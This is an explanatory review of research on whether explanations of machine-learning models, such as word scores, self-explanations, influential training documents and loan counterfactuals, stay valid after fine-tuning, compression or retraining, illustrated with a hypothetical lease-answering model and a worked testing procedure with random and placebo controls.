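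Their proof concerns importance across a whole dataset, but the same argument applies to one clause whenever two models rank two of its words differently. Of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, 68 per cent had unstable rankings, but their main examples are models that predict from tables of data, so that rate may not hold for language models.

Their remedy is to average the scores over 25 or more models and report a tie between features that the average cannot separate. The average is stable, but it describes what models trained on these leases tend to rely on, while the employee wants to know why one particular model said "No". If that model relied on "consent", a tie between "consent" and "written" is a less accurate explanation of its answer.

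Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues argue the opposite, that explaining only one of many equivalent models is insufficient and may be arbitrary. This is a good objection to treating one model's word scores as facts about news writing or leases, but a weaker one to a claim about the deployed model, because only that model gave the answer.

### Drift during fine-tuning

Seeds show how much explanations vary between separate runs. Dhayalkar measured how much they change within a run, by computing word scores after every epoch of fine-tuning. The scores lose their plus or minus signs and are rescaled to add up to 1. For each text,

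drift = 1 − rank correlation between this epoch's scores and the last epoch's

Suppose the scores after one epoch are 0.4 for "consent", 0.3 for "written", 0.2 for "tenant" and 0.1 for "flat". After the next epoch, "consent" and "written" have swapped scores. Each has moved by one rank, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2. For four words, the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8, and the drift is 0.2. Completely reversing the order would give a drift of 2.

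Two kinds of change do not affect this measure. The drift is zero if the score for "consent" rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and the other words' scores shrink but keep their order. It is also zero if "consent" switches from supporting "No" to opposing it with the same strength, because the calculation drops the signs.

Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs on film reviews and on judging whether a sentence answers a question. The average drift over 500 texts fell early in training and then stayed low. The "reasoning stabilization point" is the first epoch where the average of its drift and the next epoch's drift is at or below the run's median drift. It came at epoch 3 in all 24 runs, when accuracy was between 0.2 and 1.8 percentage points below its peak.

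The rule almost guarantees that agreement between runs. Five epochs give four drift values, for epochs 2 to 5, and the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two. If drift falls at every epoch, the middle two are the values for epochs 3 and 4. At epoch 3, the rule compares the average of those same two values with the median, so the two are equal. Drifts of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 therefore give epoch 3, but so do drifts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which would mean that the explanations were still changing a great deal. The falling curve is evidence that explanations settle down during fine-tuning, but the epoch of the stabilization point adds very little to that evidence.

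Explanations can also stabilize while the model relies on a shortcut. In half of the 24 runs, the training texts contained the giveaway token that Dhayalkar planted, and that token's share of the word scores peaked near epoch 3. A developer who chose the checkpoint where explanations stabilized would have picked a model near its peak reliance on the shortcut.

Small changes between epochs can add up, so low drift from one epoch to the next doesn't show that an old explanation still holds. The company would have to compare the new scores with those from the checkpoint that produced the stored explanation. Low drift also doesn't show that the explanation would hold for other seeds, since the scores can stabilize in two runs but rank different words highest.

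### Compressed models that explain themselves

Compression is a useful test for written explanations because it changes a model's parameters without teaching it anything new. Wang and colleagues studied Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion. They compared each full-precision model with versions stored at four or eight bits per parameter, using the quantization methods GPTQ, AWQ and the integer method in the bitsandbytes software.

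The models produced two kinds of explanation on five datasets. They reasoned step by step in ordinary language, and they edited the input to change their own answer. Wang and colleagues scored the explanations' quality automatically, for instance by comparing them with explanations people had written.

They tested the faithfulness of the written explanations in two ways. The first test adds a bias towards a particular answer to the examples in the prompt, and counts an explanation as unfaithful if it does not reflect that bias. The second, CC-SHAP, checks whether the model relies on the same parts of the input for its explanation as for its answer. For the edited inputs, they checked whether the model's answer really changed.

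Quantization lowered the average quality of explanations by up to 4.4 per cent and their faithfulness by up to 3.9 per cent. For the edited inputs, faithfulness fell by only 1.5 per cent. In a study with 48 people, ratings of trustworthiness and coherence fell by up to 8.5 per cent.

Some of the cases behind these averages differ greatly. The table gives the percentage of written explanations that passed the bias test, before and after quantization to four bits. The three tasks are judging whether one sentence follows from another (eSNLI), checking health claims (HealthFC) and answering common-sense questions (ECQA).

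| Model and method | eSNLI | HealthFC | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, GPTQ | 95.6 → 96.4 | 97.7 → 96.6 | 92.2 → 90.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, GPTQ | 87.0 → 83.4 | 90.9 → 91.7 | 87.0 → 85.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, bitsandbytes | 52.6 → 56.6 | 84.3 → 64.0 | 61.6 → 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, GPTQ | 90.0 → 41.8 | 94.3 → 49.4 | 88.8 → 30.6 |

The two largest models hardly changed. The smallest model got worse on one task and better on the other two. In Qwen2.5 14B, the share of faithful explanations fell by about half or more on every task after compression. Its CC-SHAP scores, which also measure faithfulness, rose from about 0.8 to 0.9 on the first two tasks, so the two tests gave opposite results for the same compressed model.

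No quantization method was best on every measure. Wang and colleagues advise developers to check explanations for their own use case, and to prefer a larger quantized model to a smaller full-precision one if faithfulness is critical. They also had other language models rate the quality of the explanations. These models mostly agreed with one another, but their ratings did not correlate significantly with human ratings, so automated judging is a poor substitute for human raters here.

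The study compared new explanations from each version of a model. It did not test whether an explanation written by the full-precision model was still true of the compressed one, which is what the employee needs to know about the explanation on file.

### Training a model to explain itself

Fine-tuning changes a model more than compression does, and it can make self-explanations worse. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to name the most important word in a text. They then blanked out that word and counted the explanation as faithful if the model's answer changed.

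On a news-sorting task, fine-tuning on the correct answers lowered the share of faithful explanations from 25 to 13 per cent in the smaller model and from 19 to 10 per cent in the larger one. The test itself could account for part of the drop, because removing one word is less likely to change a model's answer once the model has become more confident in it.

Training on explanations worked better. Doi and colleagues blanked out each word in turn, found the one whose removal most lowered the probability of the model's answer, and trained the model to name it. When the task was to judge the sentiment of tweets, the share of the smaller model's explanations that were faithful rose from 12 to 30 per cent. After training on the correct sentiments instead, the share was 13 per cent.

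A problem with this recipe is that the training explanations describe the model as it was before training, and training changes the model. One would expect the trained model to accurately describe how it worked before training.

### Introspective Coupling

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this need not happen. Their main experiments used Qwen3-8B and a simple kind of explanation. The model answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint, such as "Hint: A", then predicts how its answer would change without the hint. Anyone can check the prediction by removing the hint and asking again.

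They recorded the original model's answers with and without the hint, and turned them into a fixed set of correct explanations. They then trained the model to reduce

−log p(explanation) + λ · KL(original answers, current answers)

The first term teaches the model the explanations. The second keeps the model's answers close to the original ones using the KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. This second term limits the change in behaviour but does not prevent it.

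Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it. The training label is therefore that removing the hint would change the answer to B. After training, the model answers B in both cases, so the correct explanation is now that removing the hint would not change the answer. A model that had only memorised its training labels would still predict a change.

When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained models usually gave the correct one for the new behaviour. They did so 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements of Reddit stories (where the cue was an added instruction) and 63 per cent for refusals (where the cue was the user's stated role). Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. It also appeared in four other models, including one with 32 billion parameters.

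The researchers ruled out several simpler accounts. Without the second term in the formula, the effect reversed and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on correct explanations of the new behaviour reached only 78.5 per cent accuracy, against about 88 per cent for the model explaining itself, so the new behaviour was not just easier to explain. When the researchers swapped internal activity between pairs of prompts, the effects on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.20 in the original model. This suggests that the trained model uses some of the same calculations for both.

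An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), also reported that models trained to explain themselves rely on privileged access, meaning that a model can explain itself better than another model can explain it.

### Following further changes in behaviour

The experiments most relevant to a company that keeps updating its model added a second set of training data with no explanations in it. In one experiment, the model learned answers to nonsense questions about invented sciences. It then correctly explained its behaviour on those questions 90.5 per cent of the time, and on new nonsense questions 79.8 per cent of the time. A second model, which had the same explanation training but not the nonsense questions, did no better than chance at explaining the first model's behaviour.

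Guo and colleagues repeated this with four more realistic combinations of training data. They added ordinary chat conversations or unusually warm replies to the training on hints, and web text or blunt refusals to the training on refusals. Each addition changed the model's behaviour, and each time the model's explanations matched its new behaviour better than its original behaviour. They also matched the new behaviour better than explanations from a model trained without the extra data.

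However, the extra training ran alongside the explanation training. The lease company would more likely teach its model to explain itself first, then fine-tune it on new leases a month later. These experiments do not show whether the explanations would still describe the model accurately after that. Mixing the old explanation data into the new training would be closer to what Guo and colleagues tested.

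The method can also fail if the fixed explanations become too inaccurate. In one experiment, the researchers controlled the share of training explanations that matched the model's current behaviour. The effect appeared when at least 70 per cent matched, and explanation accuracy collapsed at 60 per cent or less.

Other results don't fit a simple threshold. Explanations taken entirely from a Llama model matched the original Qwen model's only 53 per cent of the time, but they still produced the effect, lowering accuracy from 88 to 69 per cent. Higher learning rates moved the model further from its original behaviour, which under a threshold should have made the effect smaller, but the effect grew. Guo and colleagues say their account of when coupling happens is incomplete.

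With LoRA, the effect appeared when the added layers had a rank (a measure of their size) of 96 or more, but not when the rank was 80 or less, so a company that trains small LoRA layers might not get it. Each model also learned to explain only one kind of cue, and predicting the effect of removing a hint is very different from explaining why a lease forbids subletting.

### A stored explanation and a new one

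The word scores on file for the lease were computed from the old parameters, and later training can't correct them or the paragraph that the old model wrote about its answer. Introspective coupling helps only if someone asks the new model to explain its answer.

New word scores take little computation. In the news experiments, LRP explained 1,000 articles in about four minutes on one graphics processor. To run LRP, the company needs access to the model's parameters, which a supplier may not give. The scores come from the current model's own calculations, so the model doesn't need to have been trained to explain itself. As with lists of training examples, the company has to know how much the scores vary between seeds before it attributes a difference to the update.

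Asking the new model for an explanation requires no such access, but ordinary training gives little reason to trust its answer. Before explanation training, Qwen3-8B explained its own behaviour correctly only 14 to 18 per cent of the time, even with worked examples in the prompt. The employee should therefore treat a new explanation as a prediction. If the explanation is that the model would have answered "Yes" without the words "prior written consent", the employee can delete those words and ask again. A "Yes" confirms the explanation for that one edit, while a "No" shows that it was wrong.

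## Can an explanation be guaranteed to hold for a future model?

People can test an old explanation on a new model once that model exists, but they sometimes act on an explanation before the next update and want to know in advance that it will still hold. Researchers have developed guarantees of this kind for counterfactual explanations, but each covers only certain kinds of model change. The main evidence comes from small classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions from tables of data, not from language models. Nobody appears to have published a similar guarantee for explanations that identify the training examples behind a language model's free-text answer.

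### The loan applicant

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) describes an applicant who earns £50,000 and asks for a £10,000 loan. The lender's model refuses, and the counterfactual explanation is that it would have approved the loan if the applicant earned £55,000. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays £55,000 and applies again, but the lender has since retrained its model, and the new model refuses the applicant too.

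This can easily happen, because the usual methods look for the smallest change that reverses the decision. The changed input lies just past the decision boundary, where the model switches from "refuse" to "accept", so a small shift in the boundary can undo the reversal. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, tested the closest counterfactuals for the HELOC credit dataset. Only 39 per cent were still valid after the researchers retrained the network with new starting values.

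Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, define the robustness of a counterfactual x′ as a probability:

R(x′) = probability that M accepts x′, when M is drawn at random from Q

Q is a distribution over changed models. If the lender could retrain its model in 100 equally likely ways, and 94 of the resulting models would accept £55,000, the counterfactual's robustness is 0.94. Its robustness can be different for another Q.

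Q has to be limited in some way, because no counterfactual can be safe against every small change to the model. Hamman and colleagues point out that, for any counterfactual, one can construct a model that matches the old one almost everywhere but rejects that input.

### Limiting how far the parameters move

One kind of guarantee assumes that an update moves each parameter only slightly. Suppose a lender's model computes

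score = w · income + b

where income is in tens of thousands of pounds, w = 1 and b = −5.4, and the model accepts any score of at least 0. An income of £50,000 scores −0.4 and one of £55,000 scores 0.1. If an update can move each parameter by up to 0.01, the worst case is w = 0.99 and b = −5.41. The income of £55,000 then scores 0.035, so every model within the limit accepts it. If the limit is 0.05, the worst score is −0.225, and the applicant would need about £57,400 to be certain.

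*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) extends this check to neural networks. It gives each parameter a range and calculates the lowest output that the ranges allow. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) proves that this kind of certification is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. The paper therefore introduces APΔS, which tries random parameter changes within the limit.

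In Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests, APΔS used 1,378 random changes to the model for each check. If 0.5 per cent of the allowed changes made a counterfactual invalid, it would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of remaining valid under all 1,378.

Both guarantees require that the new model share the old one's architecture and have similar parameters. A fully retrained network may meet neither condition, even if it makes nearly the same decisions.

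### Checking nearby inputs

Hamman and colleagues limit how the model's outputs change instead of its parameters. Their stability measure takes k random points xᵢ close to the counterfactual x′ and compares the model's outputs m there:

stability(x′) = average of [ m(xᵢ) − |m(x′) − m(xᵢ)| ]

The first term is high if the model also confidently accepts nearby inputs, and the second lowers the score when its outputs for them vary. Suppose the model gives each of two counterfactuals a probability of 0.70. Three points near the first get 0.72, 0.70 and 0.68, so its stability is 0.69. Three points near the second get 0.95, 0.85 and 0.30, which also average 0.70, but its stability is only 0.43.

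The guarantee applies to a stricter version, which replaces the second term with γ · ‖x′ − xᵢ‖. Here γ is an upper limit on how steeply any of the models' outputs can change. For a changed model M,

probability that M(x′) ≥ stability − ε is at least 1 − exp(−kε² / (8(γₘ + γ)²σ²))

where γₘ is the corresponding limit for the old model, σ is the spread of the random points and ε is a safety margin. If the stability minus ε is at least 0.5, the new model will probably accept the counterfactual.

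Hamman and colleagues assume that, on average, the possible new models give each input the same output as the old model, and that their outputs vary little near the training data. The first assumption excludes many deliberate updates. A lender that tightens its rules after heavy losses lowers the outputs for most applicants, and the lease company fine-tunes its model to change some predictions. The margin ε must also be more than twice the average difference between the two models around x′, no matter how many points one samples.

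The strict version can be too cautious to use. With 20 features and σ = 0.1, the random points lie about 0.44 from the counterfactual on average. Even if γ is only 1, a counterfactual whose neighbours average 0.90 has a stability of 0.46, too low for any guarantee of acceptance. Since γ is also often unknown, Hamman and colleagues used the simpler version in their experiments, which the theorem does not strictly cover.

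On the HELOC dataset, moving the closest counterfactuals to more stable places still raised their validity after retraining from 39 to 98 per cent, but it made the average change to the input about two and a half times as large.

### Counting retrained models

A more direct approach is to retrain the model many times and count how many of the new models accept the counterfactual. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) does this with a method called BetaRCE. The lender describes the changes it expects, such as new seeds, resampled data or different network sizes, then trains a random sample of models with those changes.

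A small sample gives only an uncertain estimate of robustness, so BetaRCE describes the robustness with a beta distribution, a standard curve for an uncertain probability. Its two parameters, a and b, both start at 0.5. Each sampled model for which the counterfactual is still valid adds 1 to a, and each of the others adds 1 to b. The guarantee is the value that the robustness exceeds with, say, 95 per cent certainty.

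| Sampled models that accept | Lower bound on robustness |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 32 of 32 | 0.94 |
| 31 of 32 | 0.88 |
| 30 of 32 | 0.84 |

Suppose the lender wants a robustness of at least 0.9. The counterfactual passes only if all 32 models accept an income of £55,000. Otherwise, BetaRCE searches for a nearby input that passes, perhaps a higher income. The lender can use the same 32 models for every applicant.

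This method works for any type of model and needs no assumptions about parameters or smoothness, but the next model must come from the distribution the lender described. When Stępka and colleagues tested counterfactuals on other kinds of change, robustness sometimes fell by up to 4 percentage points.

BetaRCE's counterfactuals can fall short of their robustness target even when the model changes in the way the method assumes. On the HELOC dataset, counterfactuals with a target of 0.9 had an actual robustness of 0.88 after bootstrap retraining, which trains the model on a random resample of its data. Stępka and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the 95 per cent confidence level. The search may also contribute, because BetaRCE tests many inputs on the same 32 models and keeps one that passes, and some will pass by luck.

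### Eight methods on the same changed models

Researchers had usually chosen their own changed models for testing each method, so their scores were not comparable. In September 2026, Kostrzewa and Zięba compared six robust methods and two ordinary ones on the same four datasets: breast tumours, diabetes, wine quality and HELOC. For each dataset, they trained five small networks and used every method to produce counterfactuals for the same cases. They tested these counterfactuals on eight kinds of changed model, with 25 of each kind for each network, or 1,000 per dataset.

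The eight kinds of model change were new starting values, bootstrap retraining, deleted data, added data, wrong labels, different training settings, a different architecture and small random parameter changes. The small parameter changes altered only 0.95 per cent of test predictions on average, compared with 4.6 per cent for new starting values and 4.9 per cent for bootstrap retraining. The guarantees for small parameter changes therefore covered the kind of change that affected predictions least.

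The table gives the percentage of counterfactuals that stayed valid, averaged over all eight kinds of change, and the average size of the change to the input. RNCE uses the interval check described above.

| Method | What it allows for | Breast tumours: valid (%) | Size of change | HELOC: valid (%) | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APΔS | Random small parameter changes | 58.5 | 0.69 | 94.7 | 0.36 |
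| RNCE | All small parameter changes | 98.5 | 1.57 | 99.2 | 0.95 |
| BetaRCE | A sample of retrained models | 97.0 | 1.86 | 97.8 | 0.92 |
| RobX, balanced | Uneven outputs nearby | 99.9 | 1.92 | 100.0 | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict | Uneven outputs nearby | 100.0 | 2.62 | 100.0 | 1.37 |
| ROAR-LIME | Changes to a local linear approximation | 94.9 | 1.23 | 92.7 | 0.48 |
| RBR | Shifts in the data | 77.1 | 1.10 | 66.8 | 0.49 |
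| Wachter | Nothing | 67.8 | 1.16 | 52.1 | 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbour | Nothing | 94.8 | 1.55 | 83.1 | 0.86 |

On the tumour data, 94 per cent of APΔS's counterfactuals survived small parameter changes, but only 11 per cent survived retraining from new starting values. The second result is consistent with the guarantee, which doesn't cover retraining. APΔS makes the smallest changes to the input, so its counterfactuals probably lie very close to the decision boundary. Retraining can therefore invalidate most of them while changing few ordinary predictions.

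For the main test, Kostrzewa and Zięba estimated the limit on parameter changes from brief updates to the same network, which moved no parameter by more than about 0.008 on the tumour data. Separately trained networks differed by at least 0.62. When the researchers raised the limit to that level in a small trial, APΔS found no counterfactuals.

RNCE also guarantees validity only for small parameter changes, but at least 95 per cent of its counterfactuals survived every kind of change on every dataset. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to how they retrained the networks, and warn that another kind of retraining could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals. RNCE also makes much larger changes to the input than APΔS, which probably helps its counterfactuals survive.

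RobX did best, with at least 99.4 per cent of its counterfactuals valid for every dataset and kind of change. It moves each counterfactual towards a training example whose surroundings pass a stability test similar to the one Hamman and colleagues use. On the tumour data, its changes to the input were about three to four times as large as those of APΔS. Its success depends on its settings. In one version that Stępka and colleagues tested, only 81 per cent of RobX's counterfactuals on HELOC survived bootstrap retraining.

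A robustness score can also leave out cases where a method fails to produce a valid counterfactual. On the wine data, only 73 per cent of ROAR-LIME's suggestions were valid for the original model. Of those, 93 per cent survived, so 68 per cent of requests ended in a lasting counterfactual. APΔS ran out of time on about a tenth of the tumour cases.

Newer methods rely on other assumptions. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) looks for counterfactuals with high confidence and low variance under a Bayesian model. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses agreement among sampled models, much as BetaRCE does. *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (2024) trains the classifier and the explanation method together, so a lender would have to adopt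 this approach before training its model.

### What carries over to example-based explanations

Robustness can be defined as a probability for any explanation with a pass-or-fail test. For the five leases, R could be the probability that they still support "No" in a model drawn from Q, with Schoenegger and Roth's prediction support as the test. Q might contain models fine-tuned from the current checkpoint on leases from the same archive, with different seeds. The company would have to specify Q before looking at the results, because otherwise it could choose only changes that the explanation had survived.

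BetaRCE's counting rule would also apply here, because it uses only the number of passes and failures. If the leases passed on all 32 sampled models, the lower bound would again be 0.94. This would take 32 fine-tuning runs, and the bound would not apply if the company later replaced the base model.

Measuring how far the outputs moved is just as useful for language models. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) ask developers to declare before training which inputs an update should affect. The researchers then count the decisions that change on other inputs, mainly using multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions changed 22 per cent of its medical answers and 10 per cent of its other answers. Accuracy on the other questions rose by only 1.1 percentage points, so it again did not reflect most of the change.

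The method can also certify that an update changed few decisions outside its declared area. If 2 per cent of those decisions had changed, the chance of finding no change in 149 random questions would be just under 5 per cent. The test needs 172 questions without a change because it must also work for updates that change a few decisions. Most ordinary updates changed too many decisions to pass at a strict level. Updates trained to keep the old model's answers on a sample of other questions could pass at a 5 per cent limit.

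But unchanged outputs don't prove unchanged reasons, as the two-weight function showed for a single input. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove the same for a whole test set, using a feature v that is zero in all the test data:

new score = old score + W · v

The two models give identical outputs on every test input, but their gradients with respect to v differ by W. An explanation based on the old model's gradients would miss the new model's reliance on v, which affects the output only when v is nonzero. The proof shows that such pairs of models exist, but it doesn't show that they are common.

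Reporting how often an attribution method fails to find an explanation also matters. If it finds no set that supports "No" for 30 of 100 answers, and 90 per cent of the sets it finds for the other 70 survive an update, only 63 of the 100 answers have a lasting explanation.

### The closest guarantees for language models

The nearest result for language models is in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024). They turned table rows into sentences and fine-tuned two language models, T0 and FLAN-T5, to classify them. They then applied the stability measure to the model's internal representation of each sentence. The measure was usually better than the model's confidence at predicting which classifications would differ among 40 fine-tuned models. On a hospital dataset, 20 per cent of predictions were confident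 but unstable.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. It bounds the chance that the prediction falls more than ε below the stability score:

probability of a larger fall ≤ exp(−kε² / 32)

The experiments used k = 30 sampled points. For ε = 0.1, the guarantee then holds with a probability of at least 0.9 per cent, which is almost no guarantee. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 9,600 points. Like the earlier theorem, this one assumes that fine-tuned models agree on average. It covers only the prediction, not the explanation.

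For training examples, *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) comes closest to a guarantee. It calculates a range that should contain each example's TRAK score after small shifts in the training data. If the ranges of two examples don't overlap, their order is certain for those shifts. The method certified the order of 68.7 per cent of pairs when it used a measure of distance adapted to the model's features, and none with an ordinary measure.

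Part of this gain arises because the adapted measure treats shifts in the directions that most disturb the scores as large, so the guarantee covers fewer of them. Certifying most pairs also doesn't certify a top five, because the fifth example has to keep scoring higher than others with similar scores. The test trained only the last layer of an image classifier and kept its features fixed, whereas fine-tuning a language model usually changes its features as well.

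### Free text has no single boundary

A loan model's output is either acceptance or refusal, so anyone can check whether a counterfactual still works. With free text, it is often unclear whether an answer has changed. Usama and Qadir found that processing the same chat prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of responses, even though the model was unchanged. None of their model updates could pass the certification test on open-ended chat.

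The lease company could avoid part of this problem by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, such as "No" and "Yes". A guarantee would then cover those two answers but not anything else the model might write.

RobX's advice is so robust because it moves further from the boundary, but this approach has no clear equivalent for training examples either. A lender can tell an applicant to earn £57,400 instead of £55,000, but the lease company can't change which documents the model learned from. It could show the employee those documents that support "No" in many models, but, like averaged word scores, these would explain this model's answer less accurately. Even for loans, the safer advice explains the original refusal less exactly, because the old model would have accepted an income of £54,000.

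## How can an explanation be tested after a model update?

The most direct test is to train a copy of the new model on the old examples for one step and check whether the original answer becomes more likely relative to the closest alternative. A single result means little, because a training step on almost any text shifts the probabilities slightly, and lists of examples differ even between models that a developer trained in the same way. Most of the work in this test therefore goes into the controls.

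The procedure below combines tests from several papers. All of the lease company's results in it are hypothetical.

### Before the update

The company has 12,000 old training documents and is about to fine-tune its model on 4,000 newer leases. Before it sees any of the new model's answers, it chooses 200 questions, including the employee's question about subletting. For each question, it saves the exact prompt, the old model's answer, the five documents on file and the settings of the attribution method. It also chooses a rival answer for each question, such as "Yes" for the employee's. Finally, it keeps a copy of the old checkpoint.

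The company then runs the old model twice on the same prompts. Usama and Qadir found that free-text answers can change just because the computer processes the prompts in different batches. If 3 of the 200 answers differ between the two runs, the company can't attribute a difference of that size to the update.

### Separating the answers that persisted

The old model gave "No" a probability of 0.80 and "Yes" 0.15. The new model gives them 0.72 and 0.22. It still favors "No", but the lead over "Yes", measured as the difference in log-probability, has fallen from 1.67 to 1.19.

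Of the 200 answers, 168 stayed the same and 32 changed. The company should analyse these two groups separately. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, used a similar filter with chest X-rays. They compared explanations from three image classifiers before and after fine-tuning, using only the 2,430 of 3,354 images that all three had labelled correctly both times. This ruled out corrected mistakes as a cause of any change in the explanations.

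The lease company should keep every answer that stayed the same, including wrong ones, because the employee may need to understand those too. It should also keep the 32 changed answers, since they may show the update's most important effects. The old leases can't be the reason for a new answer, so the changed answers need new explanations.

### Testing the old leases on the new model

For the employee's question, the company makes several copies of each model and trains each copy for one step on a different set of documents. The "new five" are the documents the attribution method ranks highest on the new model.

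| One training step on | Old model: "No", "Yes" | Change in lead | New model: "No", "Yes" | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.800, 0.150 | 0 | 0.720, 0.220 | 0 |
| The old five | 0.825, 0.128 | +0.19 | 0.745, 0.200 | +0.13 |
| The new five | 0.812, 0.140 | +0.08 | 0.760, 0.185 | +0.23 |
| Five random documents (average of 99 sets) | 0.802, 0.149 | +0.01 | 0.722, 0.219 | +0.01 |
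| The question with the answer "No" | 0.900, 0.070 | +0.88 | 0.850, 0.105 | +0.91 |

On the new model, the old five still raise the lead of "No" over "Yes", and by more than the average random set does. But a few random sets might do as well by luck, so the company passes the old five only if they raise the lead by more than at least 95 of the 99 random sets do. A set with no connection to the answer would then pass about 5 times in 100.

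A stricter control is to draw the random sets only from leases about subletting. Suppose 31 of 99 such sets raise the lead by at least 0.13. The old five then support "No", but so do many other leases on the subject. The company therefore has little reason to single out these five.

The last row of the table is a positive control, which Schoenegger and Roth used to check their procedure. Training on the question with its own answer should clearly raise the lead. If it doesn't, the training step is probably too small to measure support, and a failure by the old five would be uninformative. The positive control raises the lead by about 0.9 in both models, so they respond to training about equally. The drop from 0.19 to 0.13 for the old five therefore probably reflects weaker support rather than a less responsive model.

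The company repeats the test for all 168 persistent answers. Suppose 120 of the old sets pass on the old model, and 90 of those pass again on the new one. The survival rate is then 75 per cent. It excludes the other 48 sets because they failed on the old model, so the update can't have invalidated them.

### Comparing the old list with a new one

For the employee's question, the new top five documents include two of the old five. Adding 4,000 leases to the training data could change a list just by giving the method more documents to choose from. The company should therefore make one new list from only the old documents, as it did for the table above, and another from all 16,000 to see whether newer leases enter the top five.

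Overlap measures how much the list changed, but not whether the change matters. To find out whether it matters, the company has to compare the effects of the two sets on the new model. After subtracting the 0.01 for random sets, the old five raise the lead by 0.12 and the new five by 0.22, so the old explanation keeps about 55 per cent of the effect of a new one. If the two effects had been equal, the low overlap might have meant only that nearly identical leases had replaced the old ones.

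Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, made a similar comparison with fraud detectors. The detectors were isolation forests, which split transactions into groups at random and flag those that end up alone after few splits. An explanation scored each of 376 features, such as payment details, by its part in those splits. Ozechi replaced the five highest-scoring features from the original detector's explanation with typical values and measured how much a retrained detector's score changed.

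In the first of four later periods, replacing the old explanation's features changed the score by 2.7 per cent. Replacing a fresh explanation's features changed it by 3.6 per cent, and replacing five random features changed it by 0.19 per cent. Over the four periods, replacing the old explanations' features had between 72 and 77 per cent of the effect of replacing the fresh ones' features, and the gap did not grow.

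This is encouraging, but the updates were mild. The transactions changed over time, but Ozechi found no sign that the relationship between their features and fraud changed. Each retrained detector also learned from all the earlier data, so 60 to 86 per cent of its training data was the same as the original detector's. The test also measured the size of each change in score but ignored its direction, so a feature that used to make a transaction look suspicious and now makes it look normal would still count as a success. The study covers one dataset, one kind of detector and one explanation method, and it scored features, not training examples.

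### Separating the update from ordinary variation

Some of the old sets would have failed even without the newer leases, because explanations also vary between training runs. As a baseline, the company continues training the old model on the old kind of lease 19 times, each time for as many steps as the update took. It also runs a placebo update, fine-tuning the old model in the same way on 4,000 unrelated documents, such as recipes.

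| New model | Documents shared with the old list, out of five (average over 168 answers) | Old sets that still pass, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| More training on the old kind of lease (19 runs) | 3.2 to 3.9 | 100 to 111 |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated documents (5 runs) | 1.9 to 2.5 | 86 to 97 |
| Fine-tuning on the newer leases | 2.0 | 90 |

The update changed the explanations more than ordinary training did, but no more than training on recipes did. The company could therefore conclude that fine-tuning on new material disturbed the explanations, but not that the content of the newer leases was responsible. If the placebo models' results had been close to those in the first row, the newer leases would have been the more likely cause.

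If the update had no more effect than ordinary training, the chance that it would give a lower overlap than all 19 comparison runs is 1 in 20. With only four comparison runs, the chance would be 1 in 5. Testing more questions doesn't make up for having too few runs, because all 168 answers come from the same updated model. The result also covers only this kind of update, so it wouldn't apply if the company later replaced its base model.

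### A model with random parameters

All of these comparisons depend on the attribution method responding to the model. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, tested this for example-based explanations. They ranked the training examples for each test item twice, once with a trained model and once with the same type of model with random parameters. The random model has learned nothing, so the two rankings should be nearly uncorrelated.

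The test covered images, texts and tables of data. All five gradient methods passed, including influence functions. Methods that compared only the raw inputs failed because they gave the same ranking both times, a correlation of 1. Some methods that compared the models' internal representations also failed, with correlations above 0.7 on two of the six datasets. A method can therefore use the model's internal calculations and still produce rankings that depend little on what the model learned.

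BM25, the word-overlap search, doesn't use the model and would fail in the same way, so if its list survives the update, that proves nothing. But the one-step training test still applies to the leases that BM25 finds. This test does use the model, so if the leases raise the lead of "No" on the new model, that is evidence about their effect on it.

The choice of similarity measure also affects the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares an image classifier's explanation maps before and after randomizing all its parameters. The top tenths of the two maps shared only 10.9 per cent of their regions, about the 10 per cent expected by chance, but the maps' cosine similarity was 0.963. The cosine score was misleading because smooth maps without negative values tend to score high on that measure.

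For the lease company, two random lists of five from 12,000 documents would share about 0.002 documents on average. If the real model's list and a random model's list often share even one lease, the company should find out why before it trusts the method.

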